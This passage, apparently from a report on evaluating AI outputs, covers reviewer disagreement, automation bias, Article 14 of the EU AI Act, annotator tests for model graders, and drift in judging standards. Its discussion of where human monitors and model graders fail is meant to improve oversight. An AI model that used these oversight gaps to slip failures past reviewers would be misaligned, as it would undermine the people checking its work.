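The last option is to keep every label. This suits real differences of judgement, which an average would hide. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for explaining the AI's limits, and another gave 163 of those replies a 2, so the average of 3 represents neither opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas add that keeping all the labels lets developers tell whether a model was wrong or agreed with a minority of physicians.

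This takes more reviewers than many projects have. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two physicians, so any disagreement was a tie. A company also has to act even when its reviewers disagree. The bank must either send the refund promise or withhold it, so it should store that decision separately from the labels.

### Counting minority judgements in safety ratings

A majority vote can discard the only correct verdict when most reviewers miss the danger. Suppose three reviewers each notice 40% of the replies that ignore a possible suicide risk, wrongly flag 5% of the other replies, and make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 replies with 20 such failures, the results would be roughly as follows:

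| Who has to flag a reply | Failures caught | Other replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer working alone | 8 | 49 |
| At least two of three reviewers | 7 | 7 |
| Any one of three reviewers | 16 | 140 |

A majority vote catches fewer failures than one person working alone. Counting an output as a failure even when only a minority of reviewers flag it catches more than twice as many failures as the majority vote.

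A lone dissenter is also worth listening to because they may be the only reviewer who knows the customer's dialect or has worked with suicidal patients. Minority views can also be shared within a particular group. Jafari and colleagues cite the DICES collection of chatbot safety ratings, where raters' demographic background helped predict their disagreements. If one group sees a threat that others don't, the others will usually outvote it. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend treating disagreement as a reason for more careful review.

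The main argument against counting every objection is that false alarms increase with the size of the panel. If ten reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of good replies, 40% of good replies would receive at least one objection. One unusually strict reviewer could also impose their own standard on everyone. Too much caution can hurt users, and Jafari and colleagues note that strict limits on what a chatbot may discuss could drive away people who have no other support.

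How much weight a minority judgement deserves depends on what the bank does with it. If a flag only leads to a second reading, one reviewer's flag should be enough. In the example, an expert who spent five minutes on each of the 156 flagged replies would need 13 hours, and could catch nine failures that a majority vote would have missed. Blocking a customer's account or calling the police should require more than one reviewer's suspicion. The bank also shouldn't use single flags to estimate its failure rate, because it would report 15.6% when the true rate is 2%.

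## What human reviewers miss and what model graders can take over

Companies and regulators often assume that an AI system's output is safe once a person has reviewed it. The argument behind that assumption has four premises:

- The reviewer sees the failure.
- The reviewer can recognise it as a failure.
- The reviewer has the time and authority to act.
- The standard the reviewer applies is current.

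All four premises have to hold for the same output. Suppose a bank employee approves each of the assistant's replies before the customer sees it. The false refund promise will get through if the employee skims past the sentence, doesn't know the refund rules, has no time or right to object, or is working from last year's rules. If each premise holds for 90% of failures, independently of the others, the employee will stop about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Outdated standards are a separate subject, but there is evidence on the other three premises.

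### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law relies on much the same argument. *Article 14* of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

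These requirements closely match the first three premises, but they concern what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 doesn't set a share of failures that overseers must catch, and an overseer who stays aware of a bias may still act on it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover AI systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late.

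Even then, the bank's assistant, which answers questions about fees, would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assessed whether customers could repay a loan would.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and to blame the overseer when it fails. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then let the public examine the evidence.

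Imperfect review is better than none only if the bank would have used the same assistant anyway. In that case, an employee who catches 60% of the assistant's false promises reduces the number of customers misled. But suppose that without review the bank would launch only an assistant that makes false promises in 2% of replies, while with review it accepts one that makes them in 6%. The employee misses 40% of these, so 2.4% of the replies that reach customers contain false promises, compared with 2% from the better assistant with no reviewer.

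Another reply is that human oversight gives customers someone who can explain and reverse a decision, even if that person misses many errors. This is a good reason to have a complaints team with the power to reverse decisions, but not to make an employee review a queue of outputs and hold them responsible for every error they miss.

Defenders of review can also point out that much of the evidence against it comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the answer to that, but a bank employee can check a promised refund against a written rule. Review may well work better for the bank, but that is a reason to test it on the bank's own replies, which is close to what Green proposes.

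### Whether reviewers see the failure

An AI system's suggestion might lead a reviewer to overlook a failure they could otherwise have recognised. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

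The other problem is rarity, because people who seldom find what they are looking for tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search images for a target among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Both experiments used images, so people who read conversations may behave differently. But a reviewer of AI outputs faces both conditions at once, because most outputs are fine and the faulty ones are usually fluent. The commentary *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes an accuracy-trust paradox, in which people trust a more capable system more, which makes it harder to supervise.

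A better system can still be safer overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its failures. Suppose the bank replaces an assistant that fails in 10% of replies with one that fails in 1%, and its reviewers miss failures at the rates in the 2005 experiment. In 1,000 replies, the number of missed failures falls from 16 to 3. The number the reviewers catch also falls, from 84 to 7, for the same pay. Most of the improvement in safety comes from the new assistant rather than the reviewers.

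Airport security staff are occasionally shown false images of weapons to keep them alert and test them. The bank could similarly plant known failures among the replies its reviewers read. In 10,000 replies with 100 real failures, adding 1,000 planted ones would raise the share of failures from 1% to 10%. If reviewers then missed 16% of real failures instead of 30%, they would catch 14 more. At five minutes a reply and $20 an hour, reviewing the planted replies would cost about $1,670, or $119 for each extra failure caught. That would be well worth paying to catch replies that ignore signs of suicide risk, but not to catch errors over 35-euro refunds.

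Deference needs a different remedy. The employee could look up the account and decide whether a refund is due before reading the assistant's reply.

### Whether reviewers can recognise it

Even a careful reviewer needs to know more about the case than the mistake itself reveals. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, for which experts in each area supplied both the problems and the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer.

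The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50. It seemed to do worse at first because several of its answers didn't match the experts'. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the agent's answer was right in every one of those cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also had experts regrade AI answers to physics tests and found faults in how leading tests had been marked.

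Even careful experts made mistakes in Chandra and colleagues' study. They wrote reference answers to problems in their own fields, and those answers would have counted as a gold set anywhere. A company that simply scored the agent against these answers would have recorded correct work as failures, and might have trained the next model to repeat the experts' mistakes.

Weaker models made mistakes that were easier to spot, including some that would have been obvious to an expert. Two of these models took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one case it used starting data from a relevant paper when the question specified different data. A reviewer who knew the paper might have found the familiar numbers reassuring. As models improve, their failures may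 become rarer but also harder to recognise.

Doctors face a similar difficulty. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. If those physicians had reviewed the AI's diagnoses and substituted their own whenever the two differed, accuracy would have fallen to 36%.

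A sensible physician would not do that, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that a blood test rules it out. The Microsoft study compared people and AI at making diagnoses, so it didn't measure how many of the AI's wrong answers a physician would catch. Still, it shows that a doctor's review is weak reassurance on cases that most doctors get wrong.

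These results come from tasks near the limit of human knowledge, but most review work is far from that limit. The bank's refund rules, for example, fit on a page. A reviewer who misses a mistake on that kind of task probably needs better training or access to the account.

In the physics study, people found their own errors because they had a second answer to compare and time to investigate the difference. They did not re-examine the cases where the agent and the expert agreed, so any mistake that both made would still be there.

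### Whether reviewers have the time and authority to act

Software companies keep detailed records of review, because programmers usually submit each code change for a colleague to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at one company, which set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes per engineer by using AI. By April 2026, the company had reached its target and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

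The number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes roughly tripled, more changes went without human review, but more also received a written human comment. For every 100 changes the company made in the earlier period, it made about 310 in a later period of the same length. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. People were doing more careful review than before, but it covered a smaller share of the changes. Each person also approved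 about twice as many changes without comment.

If human review had been stopping a lot of bad code, its decline should have let more through. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This weakens the case for having a person review every change, at least at this company.

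This may be because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people never caught much. The damage also may not have shown up yet, since a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out a slow one.

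Open-source projects show a similar pattern, but it began earlier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among the contributors who relied most on automation, the review rate dropped below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so AI can't account for the whole gap.

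Code reviewers at least have the authority to refuse a change, but other reviewers often lack it. The OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker could not make that decision themselves, and GlobalLogic's raters could not lengthen their timers. Faster reading or better training would not have helped either group.

### The alternative annotator test

Since people overlook failures and run out of time, a company may want a model grader to do some of the work. To check whether the grader is good enough, the company can measure how often its labels match the majority verdict of several people. But it can't tell whether a match rate of, say, 85% is good without knowing how often one person's labels would match that verdict.

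Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that makes this comparison directly. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs.
2. The tester sets one person's labels aside and checks, for each output, whether the model or that person comes closer to the labels of the remaining people.
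3. The model's score is the share of outputs on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score is the share on which they do at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The tester subtracts a margin from the person's score, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained workers and 0.1 for untrained online workers.
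5. A statistical test (a paired t-test) shows whether the model's score exceeds the reduced human score by more than chance would explain.
6. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three of the bank's trained reviewers and a model label 100 replies as pass or fail. With three people and two possible labels, the model does better than the reviewer set aside only when it sides with the other two against that reviewer, and worse only when it contradicts all three. Say it contradicts all three on 12 replies.

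| Person set aside | Model closer | Person closer | Model's score | Person's score, less 0.15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 12 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 − 0.15 = 0.73 | Model wins |
| Reviewer B | 9 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 − 0.15 = 0.76 | Model wins |
| Reviewer C | 1 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.99 − 0.15 = 0.84 | Difference could be chance |

The model passes the test by beating two of the three reviewers, but it contradicted a unanimous panel on 12 of the 100 replies. The bank may not mind if those replies differ only in tone, but it should keep its reviewers, whatever the test result, if some of them were to customers in distress.

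Rare failures cause a worse problem. Suppose all three reviewers flag the same two replies out of 100, and each also wrongly flags three others that nobody else does. A grader that passes every reply without reading it would differ from the majority on only two replies, while each reviewer would differ on three, so the grader would score better than all of them. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjusted version for when one label is much more common, and the bank would need it.

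Whether a model passes also depends on the margin. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly none passed when it was below 0.05. A company should therefore choose the margin before it sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the instructions. But results varied within datasets. When judging pictures of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape. When judging emotional support for queer teenagers, every model did well on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine qualities, often those requiring more understanding of emotion or context. The bank should therefore test a grader on each type of failure separately.

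### A 2026 version for larger teams

The original test works only if the same people label every output, which seldom happens in large review teams. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of outputs, picks three human labels for each output, and replaces one of the three at random with the model's label. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement before and after the replacement. The model passes if the replacement reliably adds no more than 10% to the disagreement among the people.

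Alpha corrects for chance, so the grader that passes everything no longer qualifies. In the bank example, the three reviewers have an alpha of 0.37, so a drop of about 0.06 would be acceptable. Replacing one reviewer with the grader would lower alpha by about 0.19, to about 0.18.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With standard instructions, models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tried. With the best instructions for each model, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on a hate speech dataset or on a loneliness dataset where people agreed with each other almost perfectly. On the DICES safety ratings, ten of the eleven models lowered the agreement.

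One dataset, made up of small photographs of objects and animals, allowed the test to be checked against known answers. People had labelled the photographs with 94% accuracy. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. The test can therefore pick out better labellers, although labelling photographs is very different from judging whether a customer is in danger.

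The result means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. They also found that a model that follows the larger of two reviewer groups passes easily, even if it ignores the smaller one. If the bank's few Latin American reviewers read a message differently from their Spanish colleagues, the bank would have to run the test separately for each group.

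### Simple instructions for model graders

A grader's performance also depends on how a company instructs it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the model receives one complete scoring guide and gives a score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the scoring guide.
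- **List of items:** the model works through a list of separate points.
- **Criteria decomposition:** the guide is split into a tree of smaller criteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy searches for instructions that score well on practice examples.

Dev and colleagues measured how far the model's scores were from experts' scores on school essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. The single rubric did best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with their baseline graders. Metaprompting and prompt optimisation often added noise or fitted the practice examples too closely, and splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The list helped only with small models or long sets of criteria.

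A company that already has a clear written standard can therefore start by giving it to the model unchanged. Human reviewers may need something different. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the clinicians who agreed well about suicide risk used a form with 30 specific items.

In several cases the single-rubric grader was at least as accurate as people without specialist training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. At that ratio, the bank could replace $16,700 of generalist reading with about $17 of computing. But the comparison was a small pilot that covered only essays and one of the biology tests. Matching non-experts on a biology question is also a modest achievement. Dev and colleagues advise checking a grader against experts before using it. Pinterest, for example, has compared people and models on its own content.

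### Whether human labels are a fair test

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and researchers have adopted model graders too quickly. They question four common assumptions: that models can stand in for human judgement, evaluate capably, grade large volumes of output, and save money.

Their main objection to the first assumption is that researchers validate graders by comparing them with human labels that may be poor. Studies often define a quality such as "fluency" vaguely or not at all, so labellers interpret it differently. A grader that agrees with their labels may have learned to reproduce these inconsistent interpretations.

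SummEval is a widely used collection of news summaries rated by people. To score fluency, the original raters judged the grammar and writing of individual sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, with several summaries in front of them. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later papers that tested model graders against these ratings. One gave the grader its own definition of fluency, another gave none, and the third kept the original idea but added a confusing reference to "disfluency". The scales also differed, and the graders saw only one or two summaries at a time. A low match with the human ratings could therefore come from the grader, the definition or the scale.

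Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one they were given, and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. A company that asks for separate scores on tone and accuracy may therefore get two scores that both reflect the same general impression.

The alternative annotator test answers part of this criticism because it doesn't treat any one person's label as correct, but it still treats the reviewers' shared judgment as the target. If all the bank's reviewers wrongly believe that the refund rules don't cover goodwill credits, a grader that applies the rules correctly will contradict all of them and fail the test. Chandra and colleagues' physicists would also have failed a better problem-solver if they had trusted their own answers. Before rejecting a grader, a company should have someone who knows the rules read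 the cases where the grader contradicts every reviewer.

### People and graders on the same work

Omar and colleagues' results suggest that a company can combine people and a model on one panel. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed with standard instructions, replacing one person with the model raised the panel's agreement. If the bank has three reviewers read each of 1,000 replies, at five minutes a reply and $20 an hour, replacing one of them would save about $1,670. The two remaining reviewers could still outvote the model. Higher agreement doesn't prove the labels are better, though, because a model may make the same mistakes as the majority.

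Programmers already share code review with AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to help them understand a change or guide their review, and 67% edited, checked or discussed AI-written comments. Between 39% and 46% had AI draft comments under their supervision, while 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change needed the most attention.

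The order of work affects how much a person contributes. A programmer who reads the AI's comments first may check only the code they mention, as the radiologists followed wrong suggestions. If the person and the model work separately and a third reader examines only their disagreements, each can catch the other's mistakes, as happened with the physics problems. If the bank's reviewer and grader disagreed on 80 of 1,000 replies, rereading those would take less than seven hours, compared with 83 hours for a second person to read all 1,000.

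A grader is useful as a second reader only if it catches failures that people miss. In the Japanese part of the safety institutes' test, the grader rejected none of the replies that people had accepted, so it would have caught no additional failures. The bank can test its grader cheaply by having an expert look for failures in a few hundred replies that its reviewers passed, then counting how many of those failures the grader had flagged.

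## Why judgement standards go out of date

Reviewers also need a current standard. Suppose the bank's reviewers failed 4% of the assistant's replies in March and 6% in June. The assistant may have got worse, or the judging may have changed because the bank tightened a rule, reviewers began to read an unchanged rule more strictly, or new people joined the team. Drift means any change in judging that makes it impossible to compare old and new labels.

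Each cause needs a check that holds the others still:

| What changed | Example at the bank | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Goodwill credits" now count as refunds | The same reviewers label the same stored replies under both versions |
| The reviewers' understanding | Reviewers start to fail vague promises under an unchanged rule | The same reviewers regrade old replies, hidden among new ones, under the original version |
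| The outputs | A new model promises refunds more often | Today's reviewers label March and June replies in one shuffled batch, under one version |
| The reviewers | Half the team leaves | Old and new reviewers label the same replies in the same week, under one version |

The bank should start with the shuffled batch, because it separates changes in the assistant from changes in the labelling. Suppose today's reviewers, using today's rules, fail 5.5% of the March replies and 6% of the June replies. The March replies haven't changed, so the rise in their failure rate from 4% to 5.5% must come from changes in the rules, the reviewers' understanding or the make-up of the team. The remaining half a percentage point between March and June may reflect a change in the assistant, but with 1,000 replies from each month, a gap that small could easily be chance.

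### The rule on slurs for Gemini's raters

In 2025, GlobalLogic's raters began to pass some Gemini replies that they would have failed a year earlier. Rachael Sawyer, a rater quoted in the Guardian article that Casilli reproduces, said the model previously could not use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, it could repeat a slur the user had typed, but still could not introduce one itself. In April, GlobalLogic gave raters a guideline that applied the same distinction to hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies.

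Suppose a user pastes in a threatening letter that contains a slur and asks for a summary, and Gemini quotes the slur. By Sawyer's account, a rater would have failed that reply in January and passed it in March. If raters had stored 100 failed replies containing slurs, and the user had typed the slur first in 30 of those cases, only 70 replies would still fail under the new rule. On a chart, this would look like a 30% improvement in the model. Relabelling the January replies under both versions of the rule would show that only the rule had changed.

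Google told the Guardian that its AI policies on hate speech had not changed, although in December 2024 it had added an exception to its prohibited-use policy for generative AI. The exception covers cases, such as art or education, where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. The Guardian suggests that the exception reflects the same distinction between producing hate speech and repeating it for a useful purpose. Google's denial and Sawyer's account could both be true, because a company can keep its policy and change the instructions for applying it. Raters work from the instructions, so changing them is enough to make old and new labels incomparable.

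The new rule isn't necessarily worse, because someone who wants to report a threatening letter to the police may need an accurate summary of it. OpenAI's new criteria for referring users to the police likewise changed the verdict on an old account, even though the chats were the same.

A company should store the version of the rules with each label and record the date and scope of every major rule change. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for people who label Chinese court decisions, requires all three. Keeping only the names of the labels isn't enough, because their definitions can change. In the project that *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes, the definitions changed while the list of labels stayed largely the same.

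Models that grade text may ignore a new rule in their instructions, much as the image-screening model rarely changed its verdict when the policy changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did in one test and 32.2% in another. A model wrote the reversed criteria, and a few may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. After changing a rule, the bank should therefore test its grader on replies whose correct label has changed.

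### Criteria drift

Reviewers can change how they judge even when the written rules stay the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after observing nine people who had experience building products on language models.

Each participant used EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks, for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They started with a system that listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags. EvalGen suggested criteria for a good list, and participants could edit these criteria. They then marked individual outputs good or bad, while the tool wrote several versions of each check and kept those that best matched their marks.

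Grading outputs led participants to change their criteria. When they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of, they wanted to add criteria for them. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output whose list included an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

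The rule about hashtags caused similar trouble. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want "Nike" on the list, while another wanted it there without the # sign. A third participant twice failed an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier marks. Those marks would have looked reliable in a consistency check, although the participant no longer agreed with them.

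Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to see outputs to form the criteria. A rule written in advance covers only the cases its author imagined. For example, few people would think to ask whether "Nike" counts as a hashtag until they saw that a system had removed the # sign.

Giving reviewers more time might not settle their criteria. Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, so new outputs can always change them, much as new cases lead courts to reinterpret the law. Their study of nine people, each in one short session, can't show whether this happens in practice. Some of the changes in criteria may have been early learning that would have levelled off after a few hundred outputs.

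Reviewers may also lower their criteria to match what the system does. If they start accepting lists in which most, but not all, items are proper nouns, they may be correcting an unreasonable rule or excusing a common fault. The bank's reviewers should have to give a better reason for accepting vague promises of refunds than that the assistant often makes them.

One response is to base the criteria on outputs from the start. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores. This should give a team a better first standard. But the criteria still come from outputs people have already seen, so a new kind of failure could require another revision.

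Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether experts' judgements hold over several weeks. They asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one human-written idea in the second round without telling them. The average score for that idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual scores were so inconsistent that a change of less than about 4.4 points could be noise. How much weight scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards move steadily in one direction.

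Even so, the repeated idea kept the researchers from wrongly concluding that their AI system had improved. Between rounds, they adjusted the system to match the scientists' first ratings, and its new selection of ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. But the repeated idea's score rose even more, though the idea had not changed, and the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for this rise.

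The bank has to allow for the same inconsistency when its reviewers regrade old replies. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators read passages from research papers and marked the passages they found annoying. Each saw 80 passages a second time without being told. The first annotator kept the same label for 61 passages, and the second for 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to another label, so these changes nearly cancelled out.

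The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose 38 of 200 regraded replies at the bank get a different label. If 19 change in each direction, the reviewers are inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 30 change from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass, they have probably become stricter.

### When the outputs change

New kinds of output can make a standard out of date even if every reviewer still reads it the same way. Suppose the bank wrote its rules for an assistant that could only promise refunds. If a new version can also issue them, a rule against false promises doesn't cover refunds issued by mistake. *PromptOps* (2026) describes the same problem in model graders, where an unchanged grader can stop matching the intended policy because the cases have changed. A fixed set of old replies won't reveal this because it contains none of the new cases.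 Experts therefore also need to label fresh samples, though they may miss some failures if the outputs are beyond their ability.

A change in the outputs can also affect how strictly people judge them. Rare failures are easier to miss, but according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity can make people flag items more readily. Feedback on their answers can determine which happens. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that as clear symptoms became rarer, people began to count milder ones as mental illness, though the effect was small. If the bank's assistant stops inventing refund rules, its reviewers might start to fail replies for clumsy wording they used to accept.

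The best evidence that people become stricter as AI improves comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time throughout 2024. They had become harder to satisfy, though their preferences between answers had changed little.

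Chen and colleagues also found that both existing voters and newcomers contributed to the rise. Among voters they could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. New voters' first votes on the same pair were 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived.

The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. Over the same period, the models improved so much that a typical one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. The overall rejection rate reflected almost none of that progress.

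Visitors may also have asked harder questions over time. Chen and colleagues could not read the prompts, but the increase was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-question prompts in English, so difficulty probably explains only part of the rise. They identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Arena's voters had no written standard, and reviewers with detailed rules may drift less.

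A company can correct for much of this drift by keeping some unchanged outputs in the queue. For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much stricter voters had become, then subtracted that amount. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They don't recommend always removing drift, because customers may need more from an assistant than they did a year ago. The bank could report one failure rate by the March standard and another by today's.

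### When the reviewers change

Two teams can label differently under the same standard, as the two groups of MQM reviewers did. It is safest to check for this before the old team leaves, while both teams can label the same few hundred replies. If the new team fails 8% of them and the old team 5%, the bank can expect the handover alone to raise the failure rate by about three percentage points. It should then have an expert review the replies the teams labelled differently, since the new team may be right.

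Reviewers also change how they work over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators took about 20 seconds per tweet during training and less than nine by the sixth batch, and they more often gave the same label several times in a row. They worked at almost the same speed on tweets where they agreed as on those where they disagreed, so speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness or drift.

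An annotator's standard can also change between sessions. One of the annotators who marked annoying passages labelled two batches on different days. The share marked in papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but was flat within each batch. A bank that labels all its March replies on one day and all its June replies on another could mistake such a jump for a change in the assistant. Mixing replies from different months in each session avoids this.

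Replacing a model grader with a newer version also changes the reviewer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific explanation for each one. Its average score also rose, so a company that checked only the average might have concluded that the new version was just more lenient.

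Zhang and Yang propose that a company test a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before using it. If the scores have shifted but the order of the items is the same, the company can adjust the scores. If the order has changed, it has to rescore the old items. If the grader doesn't distinguish good items from bad ones, the company shouldn't use it.

A provider may also change a grader without telling its customers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests regularly having the grader score the same reference set of outputs. Changes to the company's product can't affect these outputs, so if their scores change, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method correctly identified a change in the grader in all 60 test runs.

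The usual way of watching for changes is to run an ordinary significance test after every new score. Li also found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because every test is another chance of a false alarm. The bank should use a method designed for repeated testing or fix its test dates in advance. It also has to relabel the reference set whenever it changes a rule, or a grader that follows the new rule correctly will seem to have drifted.

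### ImageNet and the limits of planning

If standards change because people keep seeing new cases, studying all the cases first might prevent this. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a test of that idea on ImageNet. The paper is about photographs rather than AI outputs, but it is relevant because the photographs never changed.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled a part of ImageNet that contains 50,000 images and is a standard test for image recognition. Each image had one label from a list of 1,000 categories, dating from 2012. Researchers had already documented many of the faults. Volkov and colleagues report that, contrary to their assumptions, this earlier analysis did not let them write reliable guidelines in advance, and trained annotators in constant contact with each other were not enough to produce reliable labels.

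The team's seven annotators trained on deliberately difficult categories, studied the images in each category before labelling, and wrote definitions. The team also gave several annotators the same images to check their consistency. These checks and the annotators' questions still revealed cases that the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team added tags for toys, drawings and reflections partway through.

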